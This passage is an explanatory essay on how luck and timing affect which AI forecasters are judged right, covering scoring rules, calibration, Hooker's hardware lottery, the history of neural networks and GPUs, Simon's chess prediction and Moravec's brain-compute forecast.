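# How luck and timing shape which forecasters of AI progress are judged right

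## What does it mean for a forecast about AI to be right, and where does luck come in?

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about what machines will be able to do and usually about when. Researchers have published such forecasts since 1950, and AI has now advanced far enough for people to give credit and blame for them. Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, wrote sceptically in 2015 about the people then worrying over AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews admits the mistake and now trusts that community's predictions much more. A forum post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, criticises one of the community's main funders, Open Philanthropy, for "bad AI timelines". Matthews now works for Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed.

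Both verdicts can be true because they concern different things. Matthews credits people with being open to the idea that AI would matter enormously, and adds that they disagreed about much else. The forum post is about dates and probabilities.

### What a forecaster can be right about

A forecaster can be right that something is possible, or right about how it will be achieved, when it will happen, how likely it is, or how it will affect the world. Forecasters who are right about one of these are right about the others less often than one might expect.

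The mathematician Alan Turing made a forecast that is unusually easy to separate into parts. Turing (1950) predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the "imitation game" well. In this game, an interrogator questions a hidden human and a hidden machine by text and tries to pick out the human. Turing defined playing well as leaving an average interrogator with no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

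In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), interrogators held five-minute conversations and took GPT-4.5, when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, for the human 73% of the time. Turing's forecast required only 30%, so he was right about the capability but about 25 years early on the date. His storage figure was much further off. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which also passed, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, and even at one bit each, storing them would take 400 times Turing's allowance. The bar was also rather low, since ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, fooled interrogators in 23% of its games.

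Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, missed the date by more. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original sources, quotes a 1957 talk in which Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. Some early researchers were also wrong about the effect. They believed that a machine able to play great chess would reveal the core of human thought, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

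Few early forecasters gave anything like a probability. The mathematician I. J. Good came close in 1959. Good thought it "odds on" that a "really useful artificial brain" would come within a century, and guessed that, if it did, it would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives a range of about 1972 to 1989, though Good did not say how likely the date was to fall within it. By 1970 Good had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to around 1994, give or take ten years.

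Two people who "predict AI by 2040" may be predicting different things. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) points out that one may mean AI is more likely than not by then and the other that it is almost certain. They may also have different events in mind. When an interviewer asked researchers about machines roughly as good as humans, Pei Wang took this to mean machines that process information on the same principles as people, while Nils Nilsson substituted machines able to do around 80% of human jobs. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at forecasts of ten years or more in many fields and found that they were often too vague to judge.

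### Compute and timelines

Many AI forecasts rest on an argument about hardware, and a handful of terms recur in them.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each the addition or multiplication of two numbers. Price-performance is how much calculation a dollar buys, and people loosely call its growth Moore's law. In the mid-1990s, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated in *Turing's Prophecy* that computer memory had improved about 16,000-fold for the same cost in twenty years, which is a doubling roughly every 17 months.

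Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. Effective compute is the amount of compute used multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. If a laboratory uses ten times as much compute as before, and better methods have cut the compute needed to a third, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

A timeline is a forecast of the date at which AI reaches a stated level, ideally given as a probability distribution over dates. A timeline based on hardware needs at least two estimates: how fast effective compute will grow, and how much of it the stated level requires. Hardware growth is probably the easier of the two to forecast. In a companion page on timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) argues that capabilities are easier to forecast over long periods than particular technical solutions, because the economic incentives for capabilities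 are stronger. His example is the amount of computation a given sum will buy.

### Scoring a probability

Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or play the system. The result, which Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out in three pages, is now the Brier score. Write p for the stated probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score on one question is (p − y)², and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Lower is better. (Brier's original version adds up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 where the modern one runs from 0 to 1.)

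Suppose a forecaster gives an AI system a 70% chance of passing some exam this year. If it passes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it fails, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Forecasters can't expect to score better by exaggerating. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. The second term stays the same whatever the forecaster states. Someone who correctly puts an event at 30% will score 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, and which score they get on a given question is a matter of luck.

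The logarithmic score gives a forecaster a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability they gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits, so a forecaster who gave the outcome 50% gets 1 bit and one who gave it 25% gets 2. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces this rule to a 1952 paper by Good, who also predicted a date for the artificial brain. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that adding up the scores for independent events amounts to multiplying the probabilities the forecaster gave to everything that happened. A forecaster who gave 80%, 50% and 90% to three independent events that all happened gave the whole sequence a probability of 36%.

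A real disagreement shows both scores at work. In November 2021 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano's write-up, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, records 8% for Christiano and 16% for Yudkowsky. In the summer of 2025 systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Leaving aside some argument in the comments over the bet's exact terms, the scores are:

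| Forecast | Brier, if gold | Bits, if gold | Brier, if no gold | Bits, if no gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.846 | 3.64 | 0.006 | 0.12 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.706 | 2.64 | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| A coin toss, 50% | 0.250 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 1.00 |

Yudkowsky scores exactly one bit better than Christiano, but without the gold he would have scored about an eighth of a bit worse. With the gold, the coin scores much better than both, so a better score here doesn't show greater knowledge of AI and mathematics.

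The two rules differ most when a confident forecaster is wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 99% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.980 and the logarithmic score is 6.6 bits. At 99.9%, the Brier score rises only to 0.998, while the logarithmic score rises to 10 bits and, at 100%, becomes infinite. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so choosing a rule involves a view about which errors matter.

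Timeline forecasts can be scored with a related rule, the continuous ranked probability score, which sums the Brier score for "this will have happened by year x" over every x. If a forecaster names a single year, the score is the number of years they missed by, so Turing's forecast of 2000, measured against 2025, scores 25. Someone who had put half the probability on 2000 and half on 2030 would have scored 7.5.

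### Calibration, and the 30% that happened

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, the statistician A. P. Dawid gives the standard illustration: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 30%, about 30% happen in the long run. Experienced weather forecasters mostly manage this, but political pundits often have not. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave a 70% chance to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time.

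Calibration is a weak test on its own, because someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every day will pass it without telling anyone which days will be wet. Suppose, in an example adapted from Foster and Vohra, that it rains every second day. A forecaster who always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A forecaster who gives 90% on the wet days and 10% on the dry ones is slightly miscalibrated but scores 0.01. Foster and Vohra also prove that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test in the long run, whatever the weather, by randomising their forecasts in the right way.

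Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single outcome cannot refute a 30% forecast. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Nate Silver's site FiveThirtyEight made Hillary Clinton a 71% favourite. Nautilus' *How to Improve Political Forecasts* reports that readers felt burned after Donald Trump won. Silver's defence, quoted by Big Think, was that the model had given Trump about a 30% chance when others gave him none. The defence is sound as far as it goes, since events with a 30% chance happen often. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point about even odds in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025), where he notes that nobody accuses the National Weather Service of giving up when it announces a 50% chance of rain.

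The outcome is still some evidence. If a rival had given Trump a 90% chance rather than 30%, the result favours the rival by three to one, which should shift opinion a little. If ten independent events were each given 30% and all of them happened, the sensible conclusion would be that the 30% figures were wrong, because if they were right there was only about a 1 in 170,000 chance of that result.

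### Four ways luck gets in

Luck comes in most plainly when an uncertain event happens to go one way. Suppose a forecast of cheap AI chips by Christmas depends on a new factory opening on time, which the forecaster gives even odds. An earthquake misses the factory by forty miles, and the forecast comes true. Luck of this kind also played some part in the Olympiad result. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the contest usually has two hard problems, but the 2025 exam had only one, which the AI systems failed to solve. On a more typical exam, the same systems might have missed gold, and Yudkowsky would have had the slightly worse score.

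Luck also enters when a trend that the forecaster assumed would continue, without justification, does continue. A forecaster in 2005 might have extended the trend of falling chip prices to 2020 and correctly predicted the date of good speech recognition, with no idea why prices were falling. That forecaster may deserve some credit for choosing the right trend, but the role of luck depends on whether there was any reason, available at the time, to expect prices to keep falling. The roboticist Hans Moravec's forecast, based on the falling price of computing, is a first real case to examine.

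A forecast can get the date right because two errors cancel. For example, a forecaster might predict that AI will be able to do a task in ten years, because she thinks it needs 1,000 times today's compute and that affordable compute doubles every year. If the task actually needs a million times today's compute, but affordable compute doubles every six months, AI will still be able to do it in ten years. Anyone who checks only the date will judge the forecast correct. This is a clear case of timing luck, where an event happens near its forecast date for reasons the forecaster did not foresee.

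Finally, people may pick the forecaster out of many after the result is known. If a thousand bloggers each answer ten yes-or-no questions about AI by tossing coins, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%. If a magazine then profiles that blogger, the luck lies less in the forecast than in the magazine's selection. AI Impacts suspects that the forecasts readers see are also skewed before any result is known, because optimists about AI are more likely to become AI experts and predictions of early dates are more likely to enter the public record.

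### What skill would be

From here on, skill means an advantage that a forecaster would show again on new, independent questions, or if events had gone differently, as they easily could have.

People can test the first half directly by asking the forecaster many more questions, but the questions must be independent. If cheap compute lifts AI performance in translation, chess and image recognition together, a forecaster who assumed only cheap compute will be right on all three, and a tally of three successes counts that one assumption three times.

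The second half is harder, because we observe only one history. Nobody can rerun the years since 2005 with more expensive chips and see whose timeline would still have been right. The problem arises even for weather. Dawid discusses a proposal to define the "true" probability of rain on a given day as the frequency of rain on all days identical to it in every relevant respect, and doubts that anyone could select such days in practice, or that different forecasters would agree on the selection. Weather at least offers thousands of days to choose from, while a given level of AI arrives only once. To decide which other histories could "easily" have happened, a judge needs some account of what drives AI progress, which is usually what the forecasters disagreed about.

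## How did available hardware decide which AI researchers looked right?

In *The Hardware Lottery*, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker (2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available computers and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Hooker writes about ideas rather than forecasters, but a researcher who spends a career on an unproven idea is in effect forecasting that it will work. If the right hardware comes late, that researcher will look wrong until it arrives.

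### Hooker's argument

Researchers have to run an idea to find out whether it works, usually on whatever machines are on sale. For decades those machines had general-purpose processors (CPUs), which carry out instructions more or less one after another. CPUs kept getting faster with no effort from their users, while a new kind of chip took years and tens of millions of dollars to design. Few people would pay that for an unproven idea. So ideas that suited CPUs produced good results and attracted funding, students and better software. Other ideas produced poor results, which researchers then counted against the ideas themselves. That judgment mattered most for reputations, because a good idea on a slow computer can fail in much the same way as a bad idea.

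Hooker's oldest example is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical computer in the 1830s. Nobody could make the parts precisely enough to build it, and engineers built the first working programmable computers about a century later. In another example, AI researchers in the 1980s mostly programmed in Lisp and Prolog, which suit manipulating logical statements, whereas neural networks mostly need fast multiplication of large tables of numbers. Researchers could still build neural networks in Lisp. Andrej Karpathy, who in 2022 rebuilt a neural network that Yann LeCun's group published in 1989, notes that the group wrote the original in Lisp, though with a special simulator that LeCun and Léon Bottou had written.

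A recent example is the capsule network, a design meant to fix some weaknesses of standard image-recognition networks. It runs slowly on current chips because its steps don't reduce neatly to large matrix multiplications. Manufacturers now optimise their chips for that operation, as Computer Architecture Today also points out. Capsule networks may be a good idea held back by hardware, or they may just not be very good. Hooker accepts that it is hard to model what would have happened on other hardware. Neural networks are a stronger example, because suitable hardware eventually arrived and researchers could run the old method on it.

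### Neural networks and graphics chips

A neural network is a set of simple units, arranged in layers and joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Backpropagation, the standard way to train one, works out how a small change in each weight would alter the network's error and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its inventors, told its history in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. Paul Werbos published a version in a 1974 thesis. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams found it again in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and dropped it. Hinton went back to it in 1985, and David Parker and LeCun also found it that year. In 1986, Hinton, Rumelhart and Williams published a convincing demonstration. LeCun's group soon used it to train convolutional networks, which apply the same small feature detectors to every part of an image.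 So the main ideas behind the image-recognition systems of the 2010s were in place by the end of the 1980s.

The results then disappointed people for about twenty years. Networks with many layers, from which researchers expected the most, were very hard to train. The statistician Leo Breiman (1995) called backpropagation networks machine learning's current "panacea", meaning a fad, which was a fair complaint on the evidence available then. On some images Breiman had of healthy and diseased bones, neural networks at the Mayo Clinic had reached 95% accuracy, and a crude run of CART, a decision-tree method he had helped to invent, reached 96%.

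In the same year two researchers made a pair of bets, which Hinton showed in the lecture. Larry Jackel, who headed a research group at Bell Labs, bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of a rival method, the support vector machine, bet that they wouldn't, and also that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Hinton says both were wrong, though Vapnik's mistake was mainly in saying "nobody". By Hinton's account, most serious machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s, and according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, many had moved to methods such as support vector machines by 2008. Anyone judging the two sides in 2008 would probably have said Vapnik was right about where the field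 was going.

Hinton's explanation is that computers had been thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets hundreds of times too small. He adds that researchers also made a mistake unrelated to hardware by setting the starting weights too small, so the training signal faded as it passed back through the layers.

Much of the missing speed came from graphics chips (GPUs). Manufacturers developed these largely for video games, which require the same simple calculations for many pixels at once, so a GPU contains hundreds of small processors that work in parallel. Training a neural network also consists mostly of many similar multiplications and additions. Hooker calls the match a fluke. The researchers had done little to bring it about, and people who played games had largely paid for the chips.

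Around 2009, researchers started to use GPUs seriously for training. At Stanford, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used a gaming graphics card, Nvidia's GeForce GTX 280, to train parts of deep belief networks, which learn from unlabelled data one layer at a time (*Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*). Training ran 12 to 72 times faster than on CPUs. For a model with 45 million weights, training on a million examples took about 29 minutes on the card and more than a day on the CPU. The recent deep belief networks they list had between 1.6 and 3.8 million weights.

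A year later, Cireşan and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, applied plain backpropagation, which they called "ancient", to the standard test of reading handwritten digits. They beat all previously reported results, including those from much more elaborate methods, and suggested that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms. Training one network took more than 10¹⁵ weight updates, or at least two days at the GPU's top speed of 5 billion a second. The GPU was more than 40 times faster than a standard processor, which would have needed about three months, and this helps to explain why nobody had done it earlier.

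The result that changed most people's minds came in 2012, in a contest to sort photographs from a dataset called ImageNet into 1,000 categories. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won with a variant of the network described in their paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label was not among its five best guesses, was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network in the paper had 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million photographs. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each with 3 gigabytes of memory and a launch price of about $500. Even at full speed, the two cards could have performed only about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time.

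The prologue also recalls that, around the time of the contest, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Within a year or two of the contest, other groups had built on the winning network and much of the field had switched to neural networks.

Methods had improved as well as chips. Krizhevsky and colleagues used a simpler type of unit that made training several times faster, and they say they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. Karpathy found that modern methods cut the error of LeCun's 1989 network by 60%, and that training it now takes about a three-thousandth of the time. Some of those methods need extra compute, though. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training so that the network doesn't rely too much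 on any of them, roughly doubled the number of training steps the 2012 network needed.

The network also needed the photographs. Fei-Fei Li's team, then at Princeton, had collected and labelled about 14 million of them despite considerable scepticism. According to Understanding AI, the team was hardly thinking about neural networks. The people who had stuck with neural networks therefore benefited from developments in games and image collection that others had brought about for other reasons.

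In 1995, someone who believed that large networks, trained on examples, would outperform hand-designed vision systems seemed to be following a fad whose results a decision tree could match. By 2015 the same belief looked far-sighted, though the core algorithm had hardly changed. Hinton has an obvious interest in attributing the delay to slow computers, but the work of Cireşan and colleagues is good independent support, because they mainly added bigger networks, more training images and a faster chip to the old algorithm. *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019) similarly argues that progress in neural networks depends heavily on the tools available, though LeCun was also one of the researchers later judged right.

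### Simon and Newell's chess champion

Herbert Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The forecast came true thirty years late, and at first seems to be the same kind of case. Simon made it in a talk written with Allen Newell and published in 1958, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length. Simon and Newell also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics would value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

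Simon and Newell based these forecasts on their progress in programming, not on faster computers. With Cliff Shaw, they had written a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems, and they believed they now had the elements of a theory of heuristic problem solving. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for picking out promising options without checking them all. Simon and Newell said that people could program "any large high-speed computer" to show intuition, insight and learning. On this view, the machines of 1957 were already nearly good enough, and the remaining work was mostly programming. The chess program they wrote with Shaw followed the same approach. According to Dr. Dobb's, the three meant it to imitate the play of human grandmasters, and it took more than an hour over each move.

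Deep Blue, which won in 1997, worked differently. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, reports that computer chess ratings rose from about 800, a beginner's level, in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. He credits this mainly to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could explore, but also to a handful of good ideas, a growing store of analysed openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. Chess also got more hardware than the rest of AI because its prestige attracted large computer companies and designers of special-purpose chips.

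By Moravec's figures, computing power doubled every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, which is a factor of 32 over Simon and Newell's ten years. If a computer had to search ten million times more deeply into the possible moves than 1950s machines could, Simon and Newell were still short of computing power by a factor of roughly 300,000. They would have needed heuristics good enough to make up the whole difference.

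Later programmers did find much better methods. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) describes tests of Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, at progressively lower speeds, matched to the home computers of earlier years. It estimates that Stockfish would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the champion whom Deep Blue beat, on an ordinary home computer of 1997. The programs people actually had on home computers did not reach that level until about 2006, so on this estimate better methods were worth about ten years of hardware progress. If the same gain applied to the largest machines, ideal software would have produced a champion in the late 1980s. Perhaps ten of the thirty years by which Simon and Newell missed would then be due to the lack of good methods, and twenty to the lack of hardware.

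That split is very rough, but another calculation also suggests that 1967 was too early. According to Moravec, the typical AI program of the 1960s ran on a machine that performed about 1 million instructions a second, compared with over 100 million for a personal computer in 1997. In the post's table, Stockfish needs to search roughly 90,000 positions per move to match Kasparov's rating of 2,860. At 4,300 positions, its rating falls to about 1,900, the level of a good club player, and a machine with a hundredth of the 1997 speed could search only about 900. So even with software from 2016, an AI researcher in 1967 would have had a mediocre chess program.

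Simon and Newell were therefore wrong about both the method and the amount of computing the task needed, and they were overconfident about their method partly because they ignored the computing. *ComputerChess History*, written before Kasparov's defeat, blames the failed forecast on the difficulty of modelling human thought. This explains why their own approach stalled, but Deep Blue won without modelling human thought. Heuristics did eventually matter, since much of Stockfish's strength comes from rules for ignoring unpromising moves, though grandmasters use different rules.

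*A Prediction Ahead of its Time* records Simon's admission that the forecast was off by a factor of four. Yet in a 1998 email exchange, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that they would make sense again in an equivalent position, for the same reasons. A computer did become chess champion, but Simon's 1957 reasons concerned imitating human problem solving, and Deep Blue's victory does little to support them.

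### If cheap parallel chips had come earlier, or never

The dates of the neural network ideas, the training times, the error rates and the loss of interest in the 1990s are all well documented. Any claim about what would have happened with different chips is conjecture, although the documented figures make some claims more plausible than others.

Suppose cards like the GTX 580, released in 2010, had come out in 1995. Cireşan and colleagues estimated that computing power per euro grew by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. If computers in the 1990s were 3,000 times too slow, which is one reading of Hinton's "thousands", closing the gap at that rate would have taken 12 to 17 years. A fifteen-year head start would therefore have been about enough to remove the shortage of compute.

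Faster hardware in 1995 would not have removed the shortage of data. As Krizhevsky and colleagues point out, labelled image datasets had contained only tens of thousands of images until shortly before their work, and ImageNet's photographs came from the web, which had far fewer in 1995. Neural networks would probably have won first at reading handwriting, and perhaps at recognising speech, with photographs some years behind. Even so, fewer researchers would have left for support vector machines, Breiman's remark about a fad would have looked wrong within a few years, and Vapnik would not have had a decade of looking right. People would remember that Hinton and LeCun were proved right quickly, and would say less about their persistence.

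The chips would have had to be cheap, however. Parallel hardware existed in the 1980s, but most neural network researchers could not buy it for the price of a gaming graphics card. Thinking Machines built a massively parallel computer, the Connection Machine, partly for AI. According to Hooker, the company went bankrupt after it lost its funding from the US military's research agency.

Without cheap parallel chips, neural networks would probably still have succeeded, but later and inside a few rich companies. If Cireşan's factor of 40 applied to the 2012 network too, training it on a pair of ordinary processors would have taken about seven months. A determined group could have done that once, but not the dozens of times needed to find settings that work. Large companies could have used clusters of ordinary computers instead. Le and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using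 Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained a very large network that way at Google. The Toronto group might then have been remembered more like Babbage, for an idea that others revived once the hardware was good enough.

Some kind of cheap parallel computing was probably on its way by the 2010s, though, with or without games. Raina and colleagues note that the clock speed of single processors had begun to hit a power limit, so manufacturers were already getting most of their gains by putting more processors on a chip. The luck was mostly in when cheap parallel computing arrived and how well its form suited neural networks.

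### Was the bet on growing compute foreseeable?

People who believe in scaling, the policy of making models bigger and training them with more compute, can object that none of this was luck. The best-known version of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). The cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but a typical research project is too short to benefit much. Researchers therefore treat their compute as fixed and build in human knowledge, which improves their systems straight away. Over a slightly longer period, far more compute "inevitably becomes available", and general methods that can use it overtake the ones that rely on human knowledge. In chess, for example, most computer chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when massive search beat Kasparov. If everyone could see the trend in computing, then relying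 on it was good judgement, and those who did so deserved to win.

This argument has considerable merit, and it counts against Simon and Newell as well as Breiman, but "inevitably" is too strong. Falling prices help AI only if AI researchers get more powerful machines, and for thirty years they mostly didn't. Moravec estimates that the computing power available to individual AI programs stayed at around 1 million instructions a second from 1960 to 1990, because budgets fell and researchers moved to cheaper machines as fast as the machines improved. Someone who bet in 1965 that AI programs would soon have vastly more compute would have waited most of a career. Also, no one could tell from the trend in prices which method would benefit.

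Some people argued for compute before the results were in. Moravec argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI tends to improve as fast as its researchers get faster hardware. In 2009, Raina and colleagues wrote that bigger models or more training data "might produce very significant performance benefits", and used GPUs to make such models practical. Cireşan and colleagues followed with their remark about hardware and algorithms, and Le and colleagues set out to enlarge the dataset, the model and the computing resources together. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". These were all reasoned claims about the future, and they were right about the value of scale.

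These researchers were less reliable on method than on hardware. Moravec's argument did not depend on neural networks. Raina and colleagues, like Le and colleagues, concentrated on learning from unlabelled data, but the network that won the 2012 contest learned from labels, using backpropagation. Cireşan and colleagues have the best record, since they backed both the hardware and the old algorithm two years before the contest.

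The researchers who developed neural networks in the 1980s are harder to credit with foreseeing the hardware. Hinton's statement that computers had been thousands of times too slow dates from 2012, when the speeds were known. In 1981 Hinton and colleagues responded to a poor result by dropping the method, and the slides for the 2012 course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues) still list very slow learning in deep networks and the need for labelled data among backpropagation's problems. The researchers of the 1980s had other reasons to persist. Neuroscientists and psychologists thought that a hierarchy of feature detectors would be a good way to recognise objects, and backpropagation was a way to learn one. Persisting for that reason showed good judgement about a method, which is different from forecasting that cheap parallel computing would make it work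 by 2012.

Scaling was still a disputed bet after 2012. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times larger than its predecessor. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essayist Gwern reports that many had expected diminishing returns from such an increase, and that most people, including Gwern, were surprised when the gains continued. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls that the usual first reaction to the GPT-3 paper was disappointment at moderate gains for a colossal cost. Gwern advocates scaling and may exaggerate the scoffing, but has little reason to invent their own surprise. OpenAI's researchers had bet a lot of money on a view that many of their colleagues rejected, which is better evidence of foresight than agreeing afterwards.

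How much foresight AI researchers showed depends on what they predicted. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak claim, that a model's error falls in a regular way as compute grows, from a strong one, that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that only the weak claim can be tested, because the strong one does not specify which abilities will appear or when. Someone who held only the strong claim could count almost any new ability as a success. Even the regular improvement described by the weak claim takes more work to achieve than it may seem in hindsight. Beren (2026), who has experience training models, writes in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that people now treat scaling as almost trivial, although it is not so easy in practice.

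Hooker has since challenged the scaling advocates directly. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) asked whether bigger is always better, and a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, argues that it isn't and that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. According to Dubach's summary of the evidence in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), the 8-billion-weight Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many weights. Hooker also finds this tendency for smaller models to beat larger ones in two years of entries to a public leaderboard, and argues that scaling laws reliably predict only a model's error during its initial training, not its performance on particular tasks.

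If this is right, people who improved the methods deserve some of the credit that now goes to those who bet on compute. But the number of weights is a poor measure of compute, since developers train many recent small models on far more text than the large models they are compared with. Hooker's comparisons are good evidence of algorithmic progress but weaker evidence that extra compute has stopped improving models, because a larger model trained with the newer methods might do better still.

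## Was Hans Moravec right about AI, or did his date come true by accident?

Moravec, a roboticist, argued that AI improves as fast as its researchers' hardware does. He made his best-known forecast in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how much calculation a human brain does and how much calculation a dollar had bought at various times since clerks worked with pen and paper. He then extended the trend until it reached his estimate for the brain, in about 2028.

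Few people took the date seriously until AI took off. In July 2026 New York magazine published a profile of Moravec by Dan Kagan-Kans, the first reporter in years to interview him, according to Understanding AI's *Introducing Dan Kagan-Kans*. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports that Kagan-Kans thinks the method was crude but the forecast hit its target. Moravec told him that things were more or less on track. Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a fuller retelling of the profile, adds that Moravec was reluctant to take credit for foresight and said that sometimes one is just lucky.

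The praise is slightly early, since 2028 is still more than a year away. It also leaves open what Moravec forecast for that year.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec built robots that steered by camera. One of them, the Stanford Cart, moved a metre at a time, stopping for 10 to 15 minutes between moves while its computer processed the images. This convinced him that computers were far too slow, and he wanted to know by how much. He could compare his programs with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because both detected edges and motion.

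Moravec's 1998 version of the calculation is the easiest to follow. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each one. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so the whole brain would need 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) instructions a second, which Moravec would call 100 teraops.

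The 1988 figure was ten times lower. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explains that he first scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10 trillion. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. That is a sensible reason, but the estimate rose tenfold without anyone having measured what the rest of the brain computes.

Moravec offered one outside check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue searched chess moves about as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3 trillion instructions a second, which is a thirtieth of that estimate. The figures agree if Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because Moravec gives no independent reason to think a thirtieth is right.

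Reviewers noticed how uncertain the estimate was. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998), Anders Sandberg doubts that the retina, which is flat and highly optimised, is a good guide to the rest of the brain. Sandberg estimates that the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina by neuron count, which implies 1 to 10 trillion instructions a second. Sandberg concludes that Moravec's estimate may be too small, but this calculation suggests it is too large. Sandberg also counts the signals that pass between small groups of neurons in the cortex, and gets 10 quadrillion, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Sandberg's two methods, both reasonable, give estimates that differ by a factor of at least 1,000.

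### Which date did he give?

The disputed sentence in *Mind Children* begins "If this rate of improvement were to continue into the next century". Moravec thought a humanlike machine would need 10 teraops. On that condition, he expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach this speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030.

Yudkowsky, who distrusts all forecasts based on the brain, takes this as a failed prediction of human-level AI by about 2010. Christiano called that uncharitable and probably a misreading. He thought the surrounding text suggested that AI would transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. He also sided with Gwern, who has long defended Moravec. Jacob Cannell favoured 2028, citing the words "Human equivalence in 40 years" on page 68.

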